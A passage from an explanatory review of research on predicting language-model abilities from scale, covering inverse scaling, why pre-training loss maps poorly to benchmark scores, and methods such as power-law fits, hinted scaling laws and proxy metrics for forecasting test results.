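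The prompt also affects whether larger models do worse. Wei and colleagues found that adding one solved example to the prompt made all four falling curves flat or U-shaped. When the example included reasoning steps, PaLM models of every size answered the pet question almost perfectly.

### How success rates can produce a dip

Zhao and colleagues found a U-shaped curve in their counting task that needs a different explanation. As they widened four-layer networks, the average score fell and then rose because the share of successful runs, those with at least 50% accuracy, fell and then recovered. The average score among successful runs rose throughout.

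For example, suppose that failed runs score zero and successful runs score 80%, 85% and 90% at three increasing model sizes. If the chances of success are 60%, 40% and 70%, the average scores are 48%, 34% and 63%. The middle size has the lowest average, although its successful runs score higher than those of the smallest size.

This describes the dip but doesn't explain why wider networks were less likely to succeed. Nobody has shown that the prize tasks work the same way, because nobody has trained those models from many seeds. On the famous phrases, scores fell in most of the model families, so unlucky training runs alone are an unlikely explanation.

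### Tests on newer models

In the largest recent test of inverse scaling, *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models that read both images and text. The models came from four families and had roughly 1 to 241 billion parameters. Within each family, they compared every pair of models on each category of question in eight benchmarks, and counted a case of inverse scaling if the smaller model got at least five more questions right. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). Between the smallest and largest models of a family, it happened in 9 of 666 (1.4%).

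Some larger models did much worse than smaller ones. On puzzles that involve fitting a missing piece into a picture, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and one with 30 billion scored 60%. The larger model uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it is arguably the smaller of the two. But a 32-billion model that uses all its parameters also scored 22 points lower than the 4-billion one.

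Many of the 375 cases could be noise. Only 133 are statistically significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons. When the researchers asked both models to reason step by step, the smaller one kept a lead of five or more in only 96 cases. But 13 categories showed the pattern in at least three of the four families, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone. The models within a family also differ in their training data and sometimes in the part that processes images, so Saxena and colleagues do not attribute the pattern to size itself.

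The recent evidence for text models is thinner. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems. On 115 of them, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with 70 billion or more. Asking for short answers cut the gap on these problems from 44 points to 15, and put the large models ahead on mathematical word problems. Hakim concludes that large models make mistakes because their answers are too long. That may be part of the explanation, but Hakim picked these problems because small models had done better on them, and almost any change of prompt would probably narrow a gap found that way.

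Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, varied how long a model reasons instead of how large it is. Longer reasoning rarely hurt 2025 models on the older Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, but it sometimes did on new tasks designed to distract them. When Claude Opus 4 had to count two items in a prompt that also contained irrelevant mathematics, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. These results don't show whether greater size still hurts the strongest commercial models on any task. Outsiders can't easily test that, because developers rarely publish their models' sizes.

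### What one run per size can show

If one trained model can do a task, its size is enough for that task, given the same text and training method. But if one run fails, most other runs of that size might still succeed. Ruling out a success rate above 26% with 95% confidence would take ten failures in ten runs.

A series of sizes is more informative, because each size is a separate training run. GPT-3 stayed at chance on the Word in Context task at all eight sizes. If each model had had a 30% chance of learning the task, all eight would have failed only about 6% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Luck could much more easily produce a jump between two neighbouring sizes. Seeing many abilities appear in the same model does little to rule this out. PaLM's gains at 540 billion parameters all come from one training run, so they are not independent evidence of a threshold at that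 size.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecaster has to predict both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. Estimating the chance of success takes many runs at each model size, which developers can afford only for small models.

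## Why does a predictable loss not give predictable test scores?

If a developer knew exactly what a larger model's pre-training loss would be, and could rule out an unlucky training run, they would still have to predict how many test questions the model would answer correctly. This is hard even for multiple-choice tests, which are among the simplest to mark.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) follows individual multiple-choice questions from the loss to the final score. Schaeffer also led the 2023 paper that attributed sudden jumps to strict scoring, and the new results limit that paper's advice to forecasters.

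### From a loss to a mark

Imagine a test that asks for the capital of Australia and offers Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. To keep things simple, assume that each city's name is a single token. The model doesn't have to write anything. The testing program reads off the probability that the model gives to each option and counts the most probable one as its answer:

p(right) = exp(−loss on the right answer)

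share(right) = p(right) / (sum of p over the four options)

mark = 1 if the right option has the largest share, and 0 otherwise

The loss here is the negative log-probability of the right answer to this one question. The model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary, so much of what is left after p(right) may go to words that aren't options, such as "the" or "located". The share leaves those words out and compares only the four cities.

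The table below compares three imaginary models of increasing size. It includes the Brier score, the continuous metric from the earlier dispute, for which lower is better.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Canberra | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| Probability of Sydney | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| Probability of Melbourne | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Probability of Perth | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 2.81 | 1.61 |
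| Canberra's share of the four | 50% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Canberra becomes more probable at every step, so the loss on the right answer falls steadily. The medium model still gets the question wrong because Sydney's probability has risen even more. The loss doesn't reflect that rise, and would be the same if the medium model had given Sydney only 1%.

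Schaeffer and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. The model answers correctly if it spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong options, but wrongly if it puts more than 40% on one of them. With four options, a probability above 50% on the right one guarantees a correct answer, and a probability below 25% guarantees a wrong one. In between, the result depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options. Forecasters often have to start from models that do only slightly better than guessing, and these models probably have many questions in this range.

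### Five model families and twelve benchmarks

To see how much this matters, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of public models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Pythia (up to 12 billion parameters) and Cerebras-GPT (up to 13 billion) include models of many sizes. For the other three families, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360, they mostly compared copies of a 7-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training, so more compute meant more training text.

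For each question, the researchers calculated how closely the score followed training compute within each model family. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the score rises every time compute does and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. On about 90% of its questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a rank correlation above 0.75 with compute. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities did not change the rank correlation, because the models stayed in the same order. But the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40% when the right answer's probability was measured relative to the listed options alone. It fell further when each answer was scored as right or wrong.

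The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The researchers compared the five measures on every combination of benchmark, model family and summary statistic, and found the expected order at least 82% of the time, whichever type of correlation they used.

Part of the last drop occurs because a mark can only be 0 or 1, so it can't rise every time compute does, and this limits the correlation. If every model in a family of eight except the smallest gets a question right, the mark never falls as compute rises, but the rank correlation is only 0.58. This doesn't affect the fall from 90% to 40%, since the probability and the share are both continuous. Each correlation is based on only about 6 to 13 models or saved copies, so the figure for any single question is rough, but chance alone would not produce the same order of measures on so many benchmarks.

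### Why averaging over a whole test may not help

Forecasters usually care about the score on a whole test. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the ups and downs in the wrong options' probabilities don't cancel out even over hundreds of questions, because the step from the right option's share of the probability to a mark of right or wrong is so nonlinear.

On two imaginary tests, a model gives the right option a 40% probability on every question. On the first test, the three wrong options get 20% each, so the model picks the right option every time and scores 100%. On the second, one wrong option gets 50% and the other two get 5% each, so the model scores 0%. The average probabilities of the right option and of the wrong options combined are the same on both tests, so someone who forecast both averages perfectly couldn't tell the tests apart.

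Real tests contain both kinds of question, so their scores will be steadier than this extreme case suggests. The study's correlations are for single questions and don't measure the error in forecasting a whole benchmark's score.

The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found it encouraging that the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute grew. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers analysed complete model families after the fact and did not try to predict a larger model's scores from those of smaller ones. They also left out tests in which the model writes its own answer, which have no fixed list of wrong options, though they suspect that similar steps separate those scores from the loss.

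### What this changes in the 2023 argument

The 2023 paper advised forecasters to prefer continuous metrics and used the Brier score for multiple-choice tests. In the newer study, the Brier score followed compute about as poorly as the right option's share did.

Both findings can be true, because a continuous metric removes the cutoff that makes a rise look abrupt, but the Brier score still depends on the probability given to each wrong option. In the Australian example, the score gets worse between the small and the medium model, even though the probability of Canberra triples. A metric can therefore be smooth and still be hard to predict, and better metrics alone seem less likely than they did in 2023 to let people see new abilities coming.

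A forecaster could instead predict the log-probability of the right answer, which is easier. But this number can rise just because all the options become more probable. Between the small and the medium model, the total probability of the four cities rises from 4% to 16%, mainly because the medium model has learned that the name of an Australian city should come next.

### How many tasks follow a simple curve?

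Some researchers skip these steps and look for a direct relationship between a model's loss on general text and its score on a task. The usual formula is

score = a × exp(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to each task. If the formula holds, plotting the score against exp(c × loss) gives a straight line, which a forecaster can extend to a lower loss.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often task scores follow the straight line. They sorted 46 tasks by the shape of their curves, using results that Gadre and colleagues published in 2024 for models trained on several collections of text. Only 18 tasks (39%) followed the line closely. On the other 28, scores either fell as the loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose in an S-shaped curve.

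The 39% is a rough figure because the paper gives no numerical cutoff for a close fit, and other researchers might sort some of the tasks differently. The 28 irregular tasks are also not all unpredictable in the same sense. An S-shaped curve is orderly when seen whole, but its flat beginning gives little indication of where the rise will start. The 46 tasks came from well-known benchmarks, however, so irregular curves aren't confined to obscure tests or tasks chosen for being strange.

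### Small changes that alter the trend

Lourie and colleagues also compared these results with a second set, which Magnusson and colleagues published in 2025. The two projects shared ten tasks and several text collections. To put the results on the same scale, Lourie and colleagues took 200 saved models from the second project, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured their loss on C4, a collection of web text.

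Three of the ten tasks illustrate how much the trend could change:

| Task | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Changes direction | Follows a clean curve |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Improves | Shows no trend |
| MMLU | Improves | Improves, but with a different shape and amount of noise |

On BoolQ, the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses for the trend to show. No one has isolated the cause for CommonsenseQA. The projects differed in network design, prompt wording and the number of solved examples, and the first project's version of CommonsenseQA had fewer answer options.

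The work on wrong options suggests why the number of options could matter. If the question about Australia didn't offer Sydney, all three imaginary models would get it right, and the dip at the medium size would disappear.

Mistakes in a benchmark can also distort a curve. The first project's testing software included the benchmark SIQA with wrong answers marked as correct, and Lourie and colleagues left it out of their analysis. A forecaster who didn't know about the error might have thought the ability itself was strange.

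The choice of text for measuring the loss can reverse a comparison between models. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, Lourie and colleagues found that models trained on the RedPajama collection did better than models trained on C4 when both had the same loss on C4 text. When the loss was measured on program code instead, the C4-trained models did better. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, the two groups did equally well at the same loss on C4, but the C4-trained models did much better at the same loss on code.

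A likely reason is that RedPajama contains far more code than C4. Models trained on C4 are worse at predicting code than their general ability would suggest, so ranking models by their loss on code places them alongside weaker RedPajama models. No collection of text is neutral enough to settle which group is better.

Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check whether test scores follow a predictable trend in their own setting before relying on one. They add that their results describe current practice, and that better methods of measuring and fitting may make forecasts of test scores more reliable.

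### Two models with the same loss

The loss is much more useful for judging models' abilities when the models have the same training text.

The best evidence comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who examined more than 6,000 saved models. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The two were related by

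L_task ≈ K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_task

E_text and E_task are the lowest losses that a model trained on a given collection could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time to see whether the models stayed on the same curve. Changing the training text moved the whole curve, while changing the tokenizer usually had little effect, and changing the size of the network, the length of text it could process at once or the settings of the training program had almost none.

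Two models show the difference clearly. Both had the same design and 417 million parameters, and both had been trained on about 8 billion tokens. One model's training data came from FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational content, and the other's came from C4.

| Loss | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over five text collections | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| MMLU | 2.24 | 5.33 |
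| ARC Easy (school science) | 5.73 | 6.25 |
| ARC Challenge | 5.26 | 5.63 |
| HellaSwag | 3.02 | 2.95 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 3.96 | 3.76 |
| Average over the five tests | 4.04 | 4.78 |

The two models look identical on general text, but the one trained on educational pages does better on exam questions and slightly worse on the two tests of common sense.

MMLU accounts for most of the gap in the average. The MMLU gap may come from the answer format, which Zhao and colleagues blamed for the MMLU jumps they studied. If the models had to reply with a letter from A to D, both had a higher loss than the 1.39 they would have gotten by giving each letter a 25% chance.

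Changing the network's design mattered far less than changing its training text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained Mamba models, which maintain a running summary of the preceding text and have no attention heads. Trained on C4, a Mamba model of about the same size had a text loss of 3.61 and an average test loss of 4.75, nearly the same as the C4 model in the table. On FineWeb-Edu the difference was larger (3.88, compared with 4.04), so the design does have some effect.

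These results concern the loss on the correct answer, which was already the predictable part of the calculation. One Mamba model never did better than guessing on ARC Challenge, yet its loss on the correct answers followed the formula as closely as it did on any other test. A good forecast of that loss would not have helped to forecast the model's accuracy.

### Why it helps to keep the training text fixed

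Two models can have the same average loss but different strengths. Suppose half of a text collection is textbooks and half is conversations. A model with a loss of 2 on the textbooks and 3 on the conversations has an average of 2.5, and so does a model with the reverse. If the two learned from different text, there is no reason to expect them to pass the same exams. Models that learn from the same text seem to improve on its parts in roughly the same order, so an equal average usually means similar strengths. It is an open question why networks as different as Llama and Mamba share this order.

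In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this regularity the "perplexity-capability correspondence". In their account, the training text determines a curve for each task, the loss determines a model's position on the curve, and the scaling law determines how much compute it takes to reach that position.

They tested this on models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, all trained on FineWeb-Edu. In one experiment, they compared two placements of the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a model within a reasonable range. They trained 384 models with one placement and 1,151 with the other, using randomly chosen settings. On the tests that such small models could do at all, models with the same loss had similar accuracy, whichever placement they used.

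A developer can use this to choose between designs. If one design reaches every level of loss with less compute, it should also reach every ability with less compute, even if the developer doesn't know what those abilities will be. But this doesn't help much with forecasting those abilities. The curves in the study were sometimes noisy and did not always rise, and researchers can't tell from a curve that stops at a certain loss what happens below it.

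*Small-Scale Experiments* goes too far in claiming that loss "fully captures capability" when the data are fixed. The largest model it tested is very small by current standards. The partly retrained copies that Zhao and colleagues studied had the same training text and nearly the same loss on it, but their MMLU scores fell into separate groups. The claim describes average behaviour more accurately than individual runs.

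Du and colleagues suggested defining an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition is limited because the loss at which an ability appears depends on the training text, so each training collection needs a separate threshold.

Developers often change the training text from one model to the next, as Google did between LaMDA and PaLM, and the curve from the older model may then no longer apply. Lourie and colleagues accept that small experiments are of limited use for predicting large-scale results when the data change, because neither the loss nor the scores of small models are a reliable guide.

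## Which methods forecast abilities before a model is trained?

Developers forecast test scores despite these problems. The best-known case is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before training began.

OpenAI estimated how often several smaller models solved each problem and sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. It then fitted a power law to the smaller models' results and extended it to GPT-4's training compute C:

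−(average of log pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and a and k are fitted constants. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that the forecast bridged a 1,000-fold gap in compute.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The method averages the logarithms of pass rates, so it can't use a problem that the small models never solve, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A new ability would show up most clearly on those problems. The average of the logarithms also differs from the usual score. If a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 10%, while the ordinary average is 26%.

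The same report includes Hindsight Neglect, an Inverse Scaling Prize task on which extending the trend from smaller models would have predicted failure for GPT-4 and later reasoning models. The task is about bets. For example, a model might have to recognise that a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5 is a bad bet even if the person happens to win. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models began near chance on this task and fell below it at around 10^22 training operations. GPT-4 reversed the decline, and Gema and colleagues found that most of the 2025 reasoning models they tested got nearly every question right.

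OpenAI said in its launch announcement that GPT-4 was its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict ahead of time. It also said it wanted to predict future capabilities "increasingly far in advance", which it considered critical for safety.

### From compute to loss to score

Many forecasters work in two steps, predicting the loss from the compute and then the score from the loss. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They fitted the first step to five models with 11 million to 411 million parameters. For the second step, they fitted an exponential curve to those five models and a sixth with 1.4 billion parameters. They then forecast the error rate of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which took about 20 times as much compute to train as the other six combined.

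The table gives the gap between forecast and result as a percentage of the true error rate, for models trained on three text collections.

| Training text | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.94% |

The forecasts of the average across tasks were excellent, but most forecasts for single tests were poor. If a model got 30% of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a forecast that missed this error rate by 80% would be off by 24 percentage points. Averaging helps because a forecast that is too high on one task can cancel one that is too low on another. But people usually want to know which abilities improved, and they can't tell that from the average.

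The result is also fragile. When Gadre and colleagues dropped the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the second step, the error in the RedPajama forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. They had also limited the average to tasks on which some model with 154 million parameters already scored at least 10 points above chance.

Even the first step, fitting a scaling law for loss, requires care when the models are small. Lourie and colleagues did this with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

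### Straight from compute to score

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple skip the loss and fit the score Q directly to training compute:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, the method first rescales the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. Suppose one model scores 5% and another with ten times the compute scores 20%. The negative natural logarithm of the score falls from 3.00 to 1.61, a factor of 0.54. If another tenfold increase in compute reduces it by the same factor, it reaches 0.86, which corresponds to a score of 42%. A straight line through the scores would give 35%, so the formula predicts some acceleration.

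Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then used it to forecast the scores on twelve benchmarks of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error was 1.5 percentage points in one of the paper's tables and 2.0 in the other. Errors on individual benchmarks ranged from half a point on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 points on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. On the same data, two-step forecasts, which predict the loss and then use it to predict the score, were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points. Krajewski and colleagues attribute these larger errors to small mistakes in the predicted loss, which become larger mistakes in the score.

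This is good evidence that many scores are predictable over a short range if the training recipe stays the same. It is compatible with the finding that only 39% of tasks followed a simple curve, because Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks and fitted the law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They report that forecasts become unreliable below an amount of compute that varies by task. Models they trained only on C4 scored at chance on code and mathematics, so the forecasts hold only for the mixture of text they were fitted on.

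The formula also has a known weakness. In the formula, log(−log(Q)) falls in a straight line as log(C) rises. Hu and colleagues tested a similar relationship with model size in 2023 and found that it departed from a straight line on some tasks, where larger models improved faster than predicted.

### Learning from other developers' models

A forecaster without a series of small models can use public ones, as Ruan and colleagues (2024) did with observational scaling laws. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as fitting a hidden scale of capability to public models' benchmark scores. In effect, the forecaster summarises each model's results on many tests, learns how this summary relates to the score on the test of interest, and uses that relationship to predict a stronger model's score.

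Forecasting from models' capability instead of their size should help when model families improve at different sizes, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did in arithmetic. But Patel and colleagues point out that most methods that do this need either a family of models of several sizes or meaningful scores from a broad range of models. On a very hard new test, most public models may score zero.

### When the smaller models score zero

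One way to measure a weak model's ability is to let it try each problem many times, as Hu and colleagues did with PassUntil, described earlier. For example, a model might solve a problem once in 50,000 attempts, and a model ten times as large might solve it once in 2,000. Both would almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 such questions, but the negative logarithms of their success rates are 10.8 and 7.6, a ratio of 0.70. If the ratio stays the same, a model ten times larger again should succeed 0.5% of the time, and the one after that 2.3%.

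The smallest model succeeds once in 50,000 attempts on average, so measuring its success rate on 100 such questions takes about five million answers. The forecast also depends heavily on the assumed formula, because it extrapolates from two tiny success rates to a much larger one.

Snell and colleagues (2024) instead trained models further on the task itself. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hinted Scaling Laws* that this method varies the amount of task data and fits a law to that amount. The extra training can lift models above chance at a smaller scale than they would otherwise need. Extending the law back to zero task data gives a forecast for models without the extra training. This works only if small amounts of task training affect models of different sizes in a regular way.

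Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford keep the model as it is and make the test easier by giving it part of a worked solution. They use three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the beginning of the solution, reworded so that it doesn't contain the final answer.
- Masking shows the solution with a random share of its words hidden.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger "teacher" model influence each token. The program adds the teacher's score for every possible next token, multiplied by the hint level H, to the small model's own score.

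They then fit one formula to the results for all models and hint levels. Leaving out the terms for the lowest and highest possible scores, it is

accuracy = σ(β₁ × log₁₀(C) + β₂ × H + β₃)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More compute and more hints both push the model along the same curve, so a certain amount of help is worth a certain amount of compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real test.

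For example, let β₁ = 2, β₂ = 10 and β₃ = −47.

| Training compute | Accuracy without hints | Accuracy with H = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.1% | 12% |
| 10^21 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 10^22 | 5% | 88% |
| 10^23 | 27% | 98% |

A forecaster with only the two smallest models would struggle to tell 0.1% from 0.7% on a normal test, but could easily measure the rise from 12% to 50% when both models get the hint. That rise determines β₁, and varying the hints for one model determines β₂. In this example, a hint of 0.5 has the same effect as using about 300 times as much compute.

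Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on Delphi, a series of openly available models trained with 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. The largest scored 25.9% on GSM8K, while every model trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored between 0.5% and 2%. Using logit mixing and only models trained with up to 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, they forecast its score to within 3 points. An ordinary fit to the unhinted scores was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it included models trained with up to 10^22 operations.

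Over several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because an S-shaped curve fitted only to scores near zero can predict almost any score for larger models. For the Qwen2.5 family, the ordinary fit to the two smallest models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would answer nearly every question correctly on AIME, a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

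Logit mixing had a mean error of 3.3 points over nine forecasts when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged several training runs at most sizes, but 10.2 points when they used only the one original run per size. This is direct evidence that the random seed matters for forecasting. Masking alone tended to give forecasts that were too low on Delphi, and truncation alone gave forecasts that were too high. Their average did well, but the two errors might not cancel for another model family.

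Weak models can't always use a hint. Delphi models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored at most 12% on GSM8K under truncation, even when given the whole reworded solution. Logit mixing solves this by steering the model more directly, but it needs a teacher model that can already do the task and that splits text into the same tokens. For Delphi, the researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the solution in its prompt.

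### Comparing a model with an expert's solution

Patel and colleagues also start from worked solutions, written by a human expert or a strong model. They give each solution to the model being tested and record how well it predicts each token from the ones before it, rather than having it solve the problem. A model that could never find the key step on its own may still rank the right token highly when given the preceding steps.

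They calculate ten statistics for each token in the expert's solution, such as whether it was among the model's five most probable tokens. They then average each statistic over the solution, using eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 "proxy metrics". Suppose a model correctly predicts "so" and "the" but misses "hypotenuse". Its plain accuracy is 67%, but if the two common words have a weight of 0.1 each and the rare one has 0.8, its weighted accuracy is 20%.

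Patel and colleagues used the proxies for three kinds of prediction. The most direct forecast of scores used a single model, OLMo-3-7B. They fitted the relationship between its proxies and its scores on ten benchmarks over the first 80,000 steps of pre-training, then used it to predict the scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further into training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a fit based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

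The proxies had the smallest error on only five of the ten tests, though. On HellaSwag, forecasts from the proxies missed by 0.3 points and forecasts from the loss missed by 9.4, but on OpenBookQA the proxies missed by 6.9 points while the forecast from compute was almost exact. To use the method early in a run, a developer must also forecast the proxy's own later value. Patel and colleagues tested this over a fourfold increase in compute and found an average error of about 3% of the proxy's range. All these forecasts are for one model as it trains for longer, and they say they don't know whether the same curves hold across model sizes.

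Their other two experiments rank options instead of forecasting scores. In one, they trained a ranking formula on four reasoning benchmarks and used it to order 18 models on two others. The average rank correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text. In the other, they used models with as few as 4 million parameters to choose between 25 training collections for a 1-billion-parameter model. With about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute, one proxy ordered more than 85% of the pairs of collections correctly. Testing small models on the benchmarks themselves took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy.

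No proxy was best in every case, so a forecaster has to choose one using tasks or earlier stages of training with known scores, and can choose wrongly.

### Forecasting the gains from reinforcement learning

Much of the recent improvement in models came after pre-training, especially from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The formulas for this stage usually have a ceiling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the share of problems that a model solves:

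score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before this training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. The researchers measure C in hours of GPU time and usually leave about the first 1,500 hours out of the fit. They then check the fit on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. A good fit on those problems doesn't guarantee a good forecast for a different kind of task.

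The ceiling is hard to estimate before a model gets near it. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 hours and B is 1.

| GPU hours | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with a ceiling | 33.3% | 40% | 46.7% | 57.6% |
| Same gain for every doubling | 33.3% | 40% | 46.7% | 66.7% |

The two formulas agree exactly on the first three measurements and differ by 9 points on the last. Formulas can be just as hard to tell apart on real data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a formula with a ceiling and one without both fitted the observed training of a 14-billion-parameter model well. The researchers also fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps and extended them to step 350, but that is a short range for distinguishing such curves.

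Researchers can partly forecast the results of reinforcement learning from the pre-trained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that models pre-trained on more tokens improved faster. Pre-training loss predicted scores better after extensive reinforcement learning than before it. However, most runs were too short to show where scores would level off, and the researchers could estimate the full curve only for models with 20 million parameters.

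### Predicting which models will become good coding agents

A coding agent works on a software project over many steps, reading files, changing code and running tests. Models that have only been pre-trained usually fail at this because they can't reliably issue the commands, so their scores don't show which would benefit most from post-training. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia propose a solution to this problem in *Before They Can Solve*.

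One method takes a successful attempt by a strong model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, and replays it, running the project's tests after every change to the code. The first change that makes the tests pass is called the "decisive step". The method then gives a pre-trained model everything before that step and measures the probability the model assigns to the successful change, whether it can pick that change out of four options, and whether it can write a working change within a number of attempts.

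The probability measure, in bits per byte, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the change's probability, divided by the change's length in bytes. Lower is better, and small differences matter. For a 200-byte change, 0.149 bits per byte means a probability of about one in 900 million, while 0.092 means about one in 350,000.

Yu and colleagues compared these measures with the scores that ten models got on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems, after post-training. When the decisive steps came from a different benchmark, the rank correlations were 0.96 for the probability, 0.87 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.95 for the models' own attempts. HumanEval, the test OpenAI used in its GPT-4 forecast, had a correlation of −0.39 with the later scores. The ability to write a short function seems to be of little use for predicting how well these models will do as agents.

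The ten models came from several developers, whose different post-training methods also affect the scores. To control for this, Yu and colleagues gave three pre-trained models the same further training.

| Pre-trained model | Bits per byte | Solved within 32 attempts from the decisive step | SWE-bench Verified after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.149 | 13.1% | 28.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.100 | 34.6% | 53.1% |
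| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.092 | 46.9% | 61.2% |

The order is the same in every column, but three models would be in the right order by chance one time in six. The agreement was also weaker for some measures when the decisive steps came from other benchmarks.

The method ranks models but doesn't forecast their scores. Gemma 4 26B, for instance, scored 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified but 17.3% on a multilingual version, although the rank correlations on the multilingual test stayed high, between 0.93 and 0.98. The method is useful for choosing which pre-trained model to put through expensive post-training, but less useful for predicting whether that model will then reach a particular level of ability.

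### How the results compare

| Method | What it needs | How far ahead | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast | Pass rates of smaller models | About 1,000 times the compute | Very accurate on the third-easiest group of problems |
| Compute to loss to average score (Gadre and colleagues) | Small models that beat chance on the tasks | 20 times the compute | Within 0.05% to 2.9% of the average error rate |
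| Compute to score (Krajewski and colleagues) | Small models at least 5 points above chance | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 1.5 to 2.0 points off on average |
| Hints with a teacher (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Worked solutions and a stronger model | 1,000 times the compute | Within 3 points on GSM8K |
| Proxy metrics (Patel and colleagues) | Expert solutions and early scores from the same run | 18 times the training steps | 2.4 points off on average |
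| Decisive steps (Yu and colleagues) | Successful attempts by strong agents | From pre-training to post-training | Rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96 |

We can't use these figures to rank the methods, because the tests and models differ. An error of 3 points matters more when the true score is 26% than when it is 80%. Researchers made most of these forecasts after the larger model existed, leaving its results out of the fit. OpenAI's registered forecast is stronger evidence in this respect, because nobody could adjust the method after seeing the result.

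### Abilities that nobody has thought to test

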